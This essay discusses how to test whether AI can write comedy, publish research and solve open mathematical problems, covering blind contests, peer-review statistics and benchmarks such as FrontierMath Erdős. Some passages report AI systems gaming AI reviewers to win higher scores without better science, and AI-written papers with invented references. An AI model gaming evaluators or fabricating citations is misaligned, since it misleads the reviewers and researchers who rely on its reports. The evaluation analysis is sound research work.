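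This is encouraging evidence that AI can now get laughs on subjects it is given on the night. But it is one critic's opinion of a contest in which everybody knew which performer was the machine. The double also started with the attitude and style Millerick had spent 15 years developing, so its success doesn't show that a system could invent a comic persona. And the show works best if the machine is good enough to be frightening but still loses.

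Other contests have the same weakness. BroadwayWorld's *WHO IS FUNNIER* describes a roast battle between a human rapper and a foul-mouthed AI version of the children's television host Mr. Rogers. The celebrity judges could presumably tell them apart easily. Millerick's team planned a follow-up in London which, according to the Royal Institution's *Comedy vs AI* (2026), would not capture live audience data but was meant to prepare the way for more scientific events.

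### Recognizing what is funny

Models may already be fairly good at recognizing jokes, which is a different skill from writing them. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to pick out the funny lines in stand-up transcripts. The best model scored 51 percent and people scored 41 percent, but this doesn't show that any of the models could write a stand-up set. Transcripts also leave out the comedian's voice and pauses, so even a reader with an excellent sense of humor might do badly.

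A system writing an original set has to recognize which of its own drafts are funny, because a person who chose for it would be supplying part of the talent. *HumorRank* (2026) offers some evidence that software could make these choices. Two AI models judged jokes by nine others in a tournament. The reported correlation between their rankings was 0.889, which means they disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. In difficult cases where both jokes were funny, people agreed with the AI judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

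That would make an AI judge reasonable to use for choosing between drafts, but a poor substitute for a human audience in the final test. A system that picks its drafts with the same kind of model that later scores them could get a high score for jokes that people don't find funny.

### Stories and screenplays

The evidence on AI fiction raises the same problems of taste. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared stories by people with stories by 12 language models. The models did worst on humor, with an average score of 3.4. A small group of the best models scored about 6 to 6.5 for humor, and the rest were significantly worse than the human writers. The human writers also scored lower for humor than for most other qualities. Each model had only ten ratings for humor, so the order of the leading models means very little.

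Scripts again raise the problem of separating the writing from the performance. Since 2022, Rapid Fire Theatre in Edmonton has staged shows called *Plays by Bots*, in which improvisers start from scripts that people co-wrote with an AI system called Dramatron. If the audience enjoys a show, it is unclear how much credit belongs to the software, the co-writers and the actors. The Oscar task in the Marcus–Brundage bet has a similar problem, because most people know a screenplay only through the finished film.

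A blind test of novels would take far more time than one of comedy. If 150 people each listened to two five-minute sets, they would spend 25 hours in total. If they each read two novels at eight hours apiece, they would spend 2,400 hours. Short extracts would take less time, but readers couldn't use them to judge whether a plot works or a character develops, which is much of what "Pulitzer-caliber" ought to mean.

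Prestige also affects how people judge a work. In an experiment that Gorenz and Schwarz cite, people found the same written jokes funnier when they thought the comedian Chris Rock had told them. Readers who believe a prizewinner or a machine wrote a novel probably approach it differently from an anonymous manuscript.

### What else might make people laugh

A skeptic can accept that an audience laughed and still doubt that the writing was funny, because people may be laughing at the machine. When a robot solemnly says something absurd, the joke is partly that a robot said it, and the same line might get no laughs from a person. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that audiences at some robot shows were rating the novelty of the premise as well as the comedy. The listeners who preferred the machine-themed set in *Not Human, Funnier* gave similar reasons. One called it more lively because people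 seldom see machines talk about themselves, which will stop being true as such routines become common.

Hiding the author from the audience deals with much of this. Researchers can also measure how much the label matters by putting it on jokes that people wrote. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, participants read that an AI joke engine called JOSH had written all the jokes they were about to rate, although 60 came from people on Reddit and only 20 from a machine. A comedy test could play one recording to two groups and tell only one of them that AI wrote it. The difference in laughter would be the effect of the label.

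The performer's skill is harder to remove from the test. A comedian can make weak material funny or spoil good material. A human voice may have helped the supposed AI special in the style of George Carlin. The British comedian Karen Hobbs performed a set by ChatGPT in London after three comedians with human-written material, and she was more nervous than usual, according to Gazeta's *Inteligências artificiais conseguirão replicar o senso de humor humano?*. She knew ChatGPT had written her script, so a fairer test would give her both kinds of script without telling her which was which.

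Laughter can be misleading, because people laugh more when others do. Some of the AI stand-up videos with stolen jokes also had laughing AI-generated audiences. One loud, enthusiastic person in a small club can have a similar effect.

People also have different tastes. In *Getting Serious about Humor*, new annotators rated as humorous only 48 percent of the tweets that earlier annotators had labeled humorous, and 16 percent of the supposedly serious ones. One listener's verdict is therefore weak evidence, even when the listener is as interested as Miessler. A test is still possible, since professional comedians face the same disagreement.

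### A draft protocol

The following rules would test whether an AI system can write a short set as well as a professional:

1. The organizers fix the model and its scaffold. Then somebody unconnected with either side draws the topics, and includes some recent or local ones for which old jokes are unlikely to fit.
2. The system and a professional comedy writer each produce five minutes on every topic. Neither can try out material on an audience. The system receives only the topic, the length and the same practical rules as the writer, and it chooses its own final version.
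3. An independent observer logs every output, including abandoned drafts.
4. Before any audience hears the sets, software searches for each joke's wording and a few experienced comedians look for familiar ideas. The same check applies to the human writer.
5. One performer delivers both sets without knowing who wrote them. In a separate round, the same synthetic voice reads both, which prevents the performer from helping.
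6. Listeners know only that they'll hear new material by two writers. They hear both sets on one topic, in random order, and vote for the funnier one. The organizers also record the laughter, with no artificial laughter added.
7. After voting, listeners guess whether AI wrote either set. If most of them guess correctly, the test wasn't really blind.

Jokes about life as a machine would reveal that the author is a machine. Banning them might exclude some of the system's best material, so it would be better to include a few topics where the human also has to write as a machine.

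Using one performer also puts the human writer at a disadvantage, since many comedians write for their own voice and character. The organizers could reduce this by hiring a writer who already writes for others and by giving both sides the same recordings of the performer. The performer would also replace the system's own delivery, so a full version of Miessler's test needs another round in which the system voices its own set and a comedian records the human-written set.

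The number of votes needed depends on the size of the difference people want to detect. If listeners prefer the AI system's sets 60 percent of the time, a one-sided statistical test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm needs about 150 independent votes to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split. Miessler asked only for routines similar to a good comedian's, so the system might not have to win. The bettors could decide that it passes if the votes rule out a share of 40 percent or less. That would also take about 150 votes if the two writers are equally good.

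Votes from people in the same room aren't independent, because laughter spreads and everyone hears the same performance. The number of votes has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of people in each room and r is the correlation between their votes. With 30 people in each room and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so the test needs about 370 votes, or 13 rooms. Each room should hear a different topic. If all 370 people heard the same two sets, the organizers would know very accurately which of those two was funnier, but they would know much less about whether the system could do it again.

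## Repeatedly producing publishable research as a test

A research test needs several papers for the same reason that a comedy test needs several topics. Its organizers don't have to find an audience, because machine-learning conferences already judge tens of thousands of papers a year, usually without reviewers knowing who wrote them. But reviewers often disagree, so the significance of an acceptance depends on how many papers a system submits and how selective the conference is.

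### Why one result isn't enough

Newman's milestones on Second Thoughts include new theorems, scientific discoveries and engineering designs. To count, a result must meet a high standard, such as publication in a competitive journal or use in a commercial product. He excluded anything that people would publish only because a machine wrote it, as happened with Racter's book. He also excluded apparent flukes and results from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which can be very useful without showing progress toward general ability. Because luck isn't always obvious, he wanted to see several results in different fields.

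In 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth claimed that large language models (LLMs) "have never done anything important", meaning that they hadn't proved a theorem anyone cared about or made a single new connection in any science. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, responded with a public question, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025). He had heard secondhand about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. An LLM explained the problem and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online, even once he knew what to search for.

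Demski asked for better examples. These were the strongest that people offered:

| Example | What the AI contributed | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer immunotherapy | An idea about exhausted immune cells, which impressed the immunologist who had asked for it | Nobody had shown that it worked |
| Google's AI co-scientist | Five hypotheses, one of which matched a research team's unpublished finding | The team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system |
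| DeepMind's FunSearch | A program that found a set of 512 points with a special property, in a problem mathematicians already cared about | The system wrote millions of programs, and DeepMind couldn't simply keep running it to get more theorems |
| A mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez | A conjecture, and a more elegant proof of it than the human one | People had proved it first, and picked the elegant proof out of many wrong ones |

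Wyeth granted that the mathematics paper changed his mind slightly. One participant argued that it deserved more credit, because human mathematicians also think of many half-baked ideas and discard most of them.

Months later Wyeth still found the examples weak. He suspected that LLMs suggest many ideas and that people hear only about the ones that work. If 100,000 scientists ask an LLM for help and one suggestion in a thousand works by luck, there will be 100 true stories like the chemist's. Wyeth said that many such stories would convince him, but that a single story looked like luck.

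By the end of 2025 Wyeth thought his original argument was holding up badly, and in 2026, after losing a bet about AI progress, he came to think that very advanced AI would more likely than not arrive soon. He had called novel insight a crux, meaning that evidence of it would change his mind. But he began to change his mind because reasoning models had improved so much, when he still hadn't seen a very convincing example of novel insight.

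### Papers that AI systems have submitted

The best-known attempt to get an AI system's papers through peer review comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team submitted three papers by their system to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop received 43 papers in all. Its reviewers knew that some might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers beforehand.

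Nobody edited the papers, but the team made many choices. The system proposed about 40 ideas in two batches, and the team changed the system's instructions between batches to get more practical ideas. The team then picked three ideas, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best paper on each. They compared their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a research test should also measure that judgment.

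The team has also described this choice in two ways. In 2025 they wrote that they judged the papers' coherence and scientific quality. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, list only whether the papers fit the workshop's topic, whether the code worked and whether the formatting was correct. Picking the best science is a much larger contribution than checking the format. A log of the rejected papers would show which description is more accurate.

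When the team examined the successful paper themselves, they found that about 57 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. A caption described a graph incorrectly, and one of the claims contradicted the paper's own figure. The team's summary of the reviewers' criticisms mentions none of these faults. One reviewer had recommended acceptance but chosen a confidence level that meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

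In 2025 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the startup Intology. The conference had accepted 21.3 percent of submissions the year before. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* reports that the company submitted only this paper and that its final score put it in the top 8.2 percent.

This is a much better result than Sakana's, but Intology's claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently" is too strong. People drew the figures, corrected small errors, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to the reviewers, which can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. People also chose which paper to submit, since Intology says it submitted this one because it considered the contribution valuable enough. Intology doesn't say how many other papers Zochi had written.

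Two newer trials don't settle the question. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped write a paper accepted for a main conference talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. People thoroughly checked and edited the paper before submission, and *The Agentic Scientist* stresses that they used the system as a tool. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers scored higher on average than papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. But AI reviewers gave those scores, and the system started from the problems and code of accepted papers, so people had already chosen worthwhile problems for it.

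Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Three AI models reviewed every paper, and a human expert read the 79 with the best scores. An acceptance there can't count under Newman's rules, because the conference was for papers by machines.

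Its disclosure form is still useful because it required the human coauthors to estimate AI's share of the work at each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing. Papers with at least 95 percent AI work at every stage made up 23.3 percent of submissions but only 14.9 percent of acceptances, so the conference accepted about 12 percent of these fully AI-driven papers and about 21 percent of the rest. The shares imply that about seven fully AI-driven papers were accepted, but *The Denario project* (2025), which describes the system behind one of them, counts only five. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of all submissions.

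### Asking the people who already did the research

Conference reviewers spend a few hours on a paper, but someone who has worked on the same question for months can judge it much better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Newman, used this idea for what they call shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. A member of the team behind each paper then reviewed the agent's answer as a conference submission.

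One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and separate credit for experiments. Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, fixed crashing computers, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. The agents didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiment that they would.

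The agents' judgment was much worse. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting a shift in the data and found that none worked. It concluded that no such signal inside the model was useful, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half their model credit unspent. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

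The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewer built into the scaffold never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with better data. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. *ScientistTwo* used the same tool for some of its favorable scores.

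There are good reasons not to treat these two rejections as final. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they had answered the questions in their own way, which might have made them harsh. Two papers are also a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and found nearly all the same weaknesses. But GPT-6 Astra came out less than a month after they published, so their study is good evidence about the models of mid-2026 and weaker evidence about later ones.

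### How much reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured the reliability of its peer review by sending the same papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 percent, in the larger 2021 experiment. Two committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent.

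The 23 percent disagreement rate understates how often the committees disagreed about accepted papers, because both committees rejected most submissions. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about 49 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent when the first rejected it. Acceptance by one committee therefore roughly triples the chance of acceptance by another, which makes it useful but far from decisive evidence.

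ICLR has the same problem. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used the conference's records from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulated disagreement matched the NeurIPS figure for 2021.

A more selective conference doesn't necessarily give a more reliable verdict. NeurIPS gives a small share of accepted papers a talk or a special mention. If it had accepted only those papers in 2021, one committee would have rejected 89 percent of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. If that is still true, a long run of rejections would be strong evidence against an AI system, but a single acceptance would only weakly support it.

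### What luck alone would produce

Call a paper average if its chance of acceptance equals the venue's acceptance rate. If somebody submits three average papers to a venue that accepts two thirds, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1/3)³ = 26/27 ≈ 96%

This is close to what happened with Sakana's three papers, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. Their one success therefore gives no reason to think that the system writes better papers than the workshop usually receives, though it is some evidence that the system isn't hopeless. A system whose papers each had a 10 percent chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted 27 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for a system whose papers each had the usual 70 percent chance, so the result favors the second system by about 3.6 to 1.

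At a venue that accepts a quarter, the chance that at least five of six average papers succeed is

6 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁶ = 19/4,096 ≈ 0.5%

An AI system that passed this test would almost certainly have some research ability, but a good system would usually fail. A typical accepted NeurIPS paper has only about an even chance of being accepted by a new committee. A system that wrote papers of that quality would get at least five of six accepted just 11 percent of the time, so failing the test would be weak evidence against it.

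More papers and a lower pass mark work better, as this table shows. "Good" papers have a 50 percent chance each.

| Result | Venue accepts | Chance with average papers | Chance with good papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 1 | 21% | 21% | 50% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 25% | 0.5% | 11% |
| At least 9 of 20 | 25% | 4% | 75% |

All these figures assume that the results are independent, meaning that once the system's general ability is known, the acceptance or rejection of one paper doesn't change the odds for the others. This assumption may easily be false for papers by one system. Suppose it writes six papers, three using one method and three using another, and reviewers either accept all the papers that use a given method or reject them all. Getting at least five acceptances then requires only that both methods succeed, which has a chance of 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. That is more than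 ten times the 0.5 percent above. The results are closer to independent when the papers cover different subjects and go to different reviewers.

The figures also hold only if somebody counts every submission. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate that the original AI Scientist could write a paper for about $15. A developer could spend $360 on 24 average papers, send them to venues that accept a quarter of submissions, and expect about six acceptances. If the developer announced only those six, the record would look superb. Kirgis and colleagues list such undisclosed failures among the main weaknesses of blind peer review as a test of AI.

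### Objections to counting papers

Wyeth asked for something important, and most publishable papers aren't important. NeurIPS alone accepted 2,334 papers in 2021. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up its papers and found no correlation between the accepted papers' review scores and their citation counts. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, but this still suggests that high scores don't reliably identify important work.

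This objection is a good reason not to call such a system a great scientist. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI can do an ordinary researcher's work, because most human researchers' papers would also fail Wyeth's standard. A system that could reliably write solid, minor papers in many fields would be a very big change.

Acceptance doesn't prove that anyone read a paper carefully. In its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, ACL reported that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference cited literature that doesn't exist. Reviewers had already caught many other papers with the same fault. Fortune (2026) described a similar search for invented citations in NeurIPS papers. Anyone using research as a test therefore has to check the results as well as count acceptances.

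Mass submission is a separate problem. NeurIPS received 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026). In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited how many papers each author could submit per month. Large numbers of bad papers leave reviewers less time for each one and can also make acceptance easier. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 serious submissions and accepts a quarter of them. Automated systems then add 10,000 papers that have no chance of acceptance. If the conference still accepts a quarter of the total, it accepts 7,500 papers, and a serious paper's chance of acceptance rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. Without any improvement in the research, the chance that at least five of six average serious papers are accepted rises from 0.5 to about 3 percent.

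Reviewers also use AI. The company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, though *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which cites the estimate, notes that it hasn't been peer-reviewed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that organizers of the 2026 AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labeled AI review, which included no score and didn't replace any human reviewers.

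An AI system whose research is being tested could learn to get higher scores from AI reviewers without doing better science. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) surveys experiments in which AI reviewers scored fabricated papers high enough for acceptance, and in which changing the style changed the scores even though the reported content stayed the same. At Agents4Science, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave papers an average score of 4.23 out of 6, while GPT-5 gave the same papers an average of 2.30. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were incomplete or that the authors had reported only the favorable results.

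AI reviewers also weaken the assumption of independence, because they tend to make the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The overlap was 21.0 percent between two AI reviewers and 3.1 percent between two human reviewers. If several reviewers of a paper consult similar models, their reviews may be closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

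### A draft research test

These rules would deal with most of the objections:

1. The organizers fix the model and its scaffold, then publicly register 20 submissions, the venues and a pass mark of nine. Each venue accepts about a quarter of its papers. The submissions cover at least four fields, with no more than five in any one.
2. The system receives only the name of a field. It chooses its own problems, decides which papers to submit and writes its own replies to the reviewers. An independent observer logs everything, including the papers it abandons.
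3. The venue's chief editors know which papers come from the system and have agreed to take part. The reviewers, and the editors who decide on individual papers, know only that some submissions may come from AI, and they can opt out.
4. Reviewers may not use AI to write their reviews. This rule also covers a few hundred randomly chosen human papers, so that it doesn't reveal which papers belong to the system.
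5. An independent team repeats the main experiment or checks the main argument of every accepted paper, and confirms that its references exist. A paper that fails doesn't count toward the nine.
6. A year later, specialists compare each successful paper with a human paper that the same venue accepted. They look for errors found since and for researchers who have used the result, ignoring anyone who cites the paper only because AI wrote it.

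The human papers in the fourth rule also solve the problem of a changing acceptance rate. If reviewers accept 37 percent of them because the venue received so many hopeless submissions, nine out of 20 is no longer impressive, and the organizers should agree in advance how to raise the pass mark in response. The independent team should also try to replicate some of the accepted human papers, because plenty of honest research also fails to replicate.

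Sakana's trial shows that the third rule is practical, since ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organizers both cooperated. But the team withdrew their successful paper before publication to avoid setting a precedent, so other researchers can't build on it. A year-long check would need venues to publish the system's papers and label them clearly once the decisions are final. The label might discourage some researchers from using the results, so the specialists should also read a few unlabeled pairs of papers and say which paper in each pair is more valuable.

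Replication would take less work if the papers came in a different format. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes that researchers submit a 1,500-word brief and a software-verifiable appendix of any length. People would decide whether the work was worth doing, and AI models would check the experimental record. This division seems sensible, because fluent writing now takes little effort and the agents in the Kirgis study had most trouble deciding what was worth doing.

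Twenty papers would need about 60 reviews, mostly from unpaid volunteers. The agents in the Kirgis study spent more than $1,000 of model credit on each paper, but that is a small demand compared with so much expert time. So a developer should first try a few shadow evaluations, with the original researchers' consent, and submit papers to the conferences only if those researchers would accept some of them, a condition Opus 4.8 wouldn't have met.

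## Solving open problems as a test

Reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is good enough to publish, but they can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Developers can therefore get a clearer verdict by testing an AI system on open problems, which are precise questions that nobody has answered yet.

Someone other than the developer posed the open problem, often decades earlier, so the developer couldn't adjust it to suit the system. The system also can't have memorized a complete answer, though it has probably read many of the ideas an answer needs.

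Software can also check the answer. A proof assistant is a program that reads a proof written as code and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians and AI companies often use one called Lean. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the open problem. If somebody left out a condition, the AI might have proved something trivial.

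A system that solves open problems hasn't shown that it can find good ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them.

An open problem isn't necessarily hard or important either. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and forgotten until the website made them popular. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A problem makes a better test if experts have already called it important and failed to solve it.

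### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős found more pairs in the grid by using a longer distance. In a grid of whole-number coordinates, 12 points are exactly 5 units from the center, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become one unit, and a large grid of n points has about 6n pairs one unit apart. Larger grids allow distances that give each point more neighbors, but the number of neighbors rises so slowly that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better: for any fixed δ above zero, a large enough set of n points would always have fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs.

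On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many values of n for which n points can have at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

The model started from the same idea as Erdős. His grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to generalize his construction is to pick one richer number system and take more and more of its points. But the mathematician Will Sawin explained that this gives the same bound for every such system, so people had no reason to think the choice of system mattered. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems.

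The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. With that value, multiplying the number of points by 10^100 multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs per point by only about 25, but that is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. The best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds, so Erdős's original question is still open.

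People checked this proof without Lean. OpenAI researchers asked Litt to read it, and he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Victor Wang, thought the checking had gone smoothly because a complete argument takes only a few pages.

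### What people added, and what mathematicians thought

OpenAI says it was trying a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. Sawin and others later simplified the argument.

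This is good evidence that the model solved the problem itself, because people did most of their work before the model started or after it finished. It is weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many problems were in the collection. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that the result doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

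Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. Litt said it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Bloom had put the conjecture on a list of the top ten Erdős problems only a month earlier, so nobody had to judge its importance after the fact.

They were less sure how much insight it had required. Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had instead found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

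Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A short hint can save an expert only a limited amount of work, because she could try all the possibilities herself. If it picks one of 1,000 standard moves, for example, it saves her at most about 1,000 attempts. Useful hints for the unit distance problem might be to look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and then try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guessed that the full set would be fairly short, though he admitted he was speculating wildly. He also expected AI to soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

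Wood believed that similar experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. She may be right, but nobody had a reason to assemble them, and deciding where to look was a large part of the discovery. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to construct a counterexample and failed.

A later experiment is open to a similar objection. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a scaffold with many agents and no internet access. The system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution, which suggests that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. But the experimenters already knew that the problem had a counterexample when they chose it, and mathematicians hadn't known that in April.

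### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in 2026 that most evidence about AI and research mathematics didn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to fix this.

From the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours. It works without human guidance or internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program rejects the proof if the system has changed the statement or any definition behind it.

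Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models in this way. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. They published the list with these results, so only later models will be tested on conjectures from a list that was already public.

They also made less systematic attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. Across all the attempts, including the official run, it solved five:

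| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős thought that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, but Astra showed that it can fall below any such fraction.

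Astra solved this problem during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the solution. They had tracked Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. At Astra's actual prices, the solution cost $405. They were right to exclude it, although the correction isn't perfect, because Astra might have worked differently if it had been shown its true remaining budget.

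Without a fixed budget, a developer whose system fails can keep paying for new attempts until one works. The official run allowed $300 for each of the 68 conjectures, for a maximum of $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. In total, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Both results are impressive, but someone who heard only that Astra had solved five famous problems would not know which price applied.

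The failures matter as much as the successes. Astra made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had even a 2 percent chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3 percent of the time. So most of these problems were probably well beyond Astra at the budgets it had, which the successes alone could not have shown.

The score may still understate Astra's ability. A system can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks a result that the argument needs. The conjectures also aren't completely independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom admits that a single insight could conceivably solve all seven, though he would be very surprised. If that happened, a jump from five solutions to 12 would be less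 impressive than it looked.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems it chose in 2000. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so in any case where this happened, the equations would have stopped describing the fluid properly.

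On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that some 10,000 agents running on its internal model had found a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. The search took about 88 hours, and Astra's Lean version took another 17. The fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which Clay's official statement of the problem allows.

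OpenAI's staff were more involved than they had been with the unit distance problem. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded. The ideas came from the agents, but the staff had some influence over which ones the agents pursued.

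OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the project's computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million. Both estimates exceed the roughly $1 million that Marcus and Brundage suggested for each task in their bet, including the Nobel-caliber discovery.

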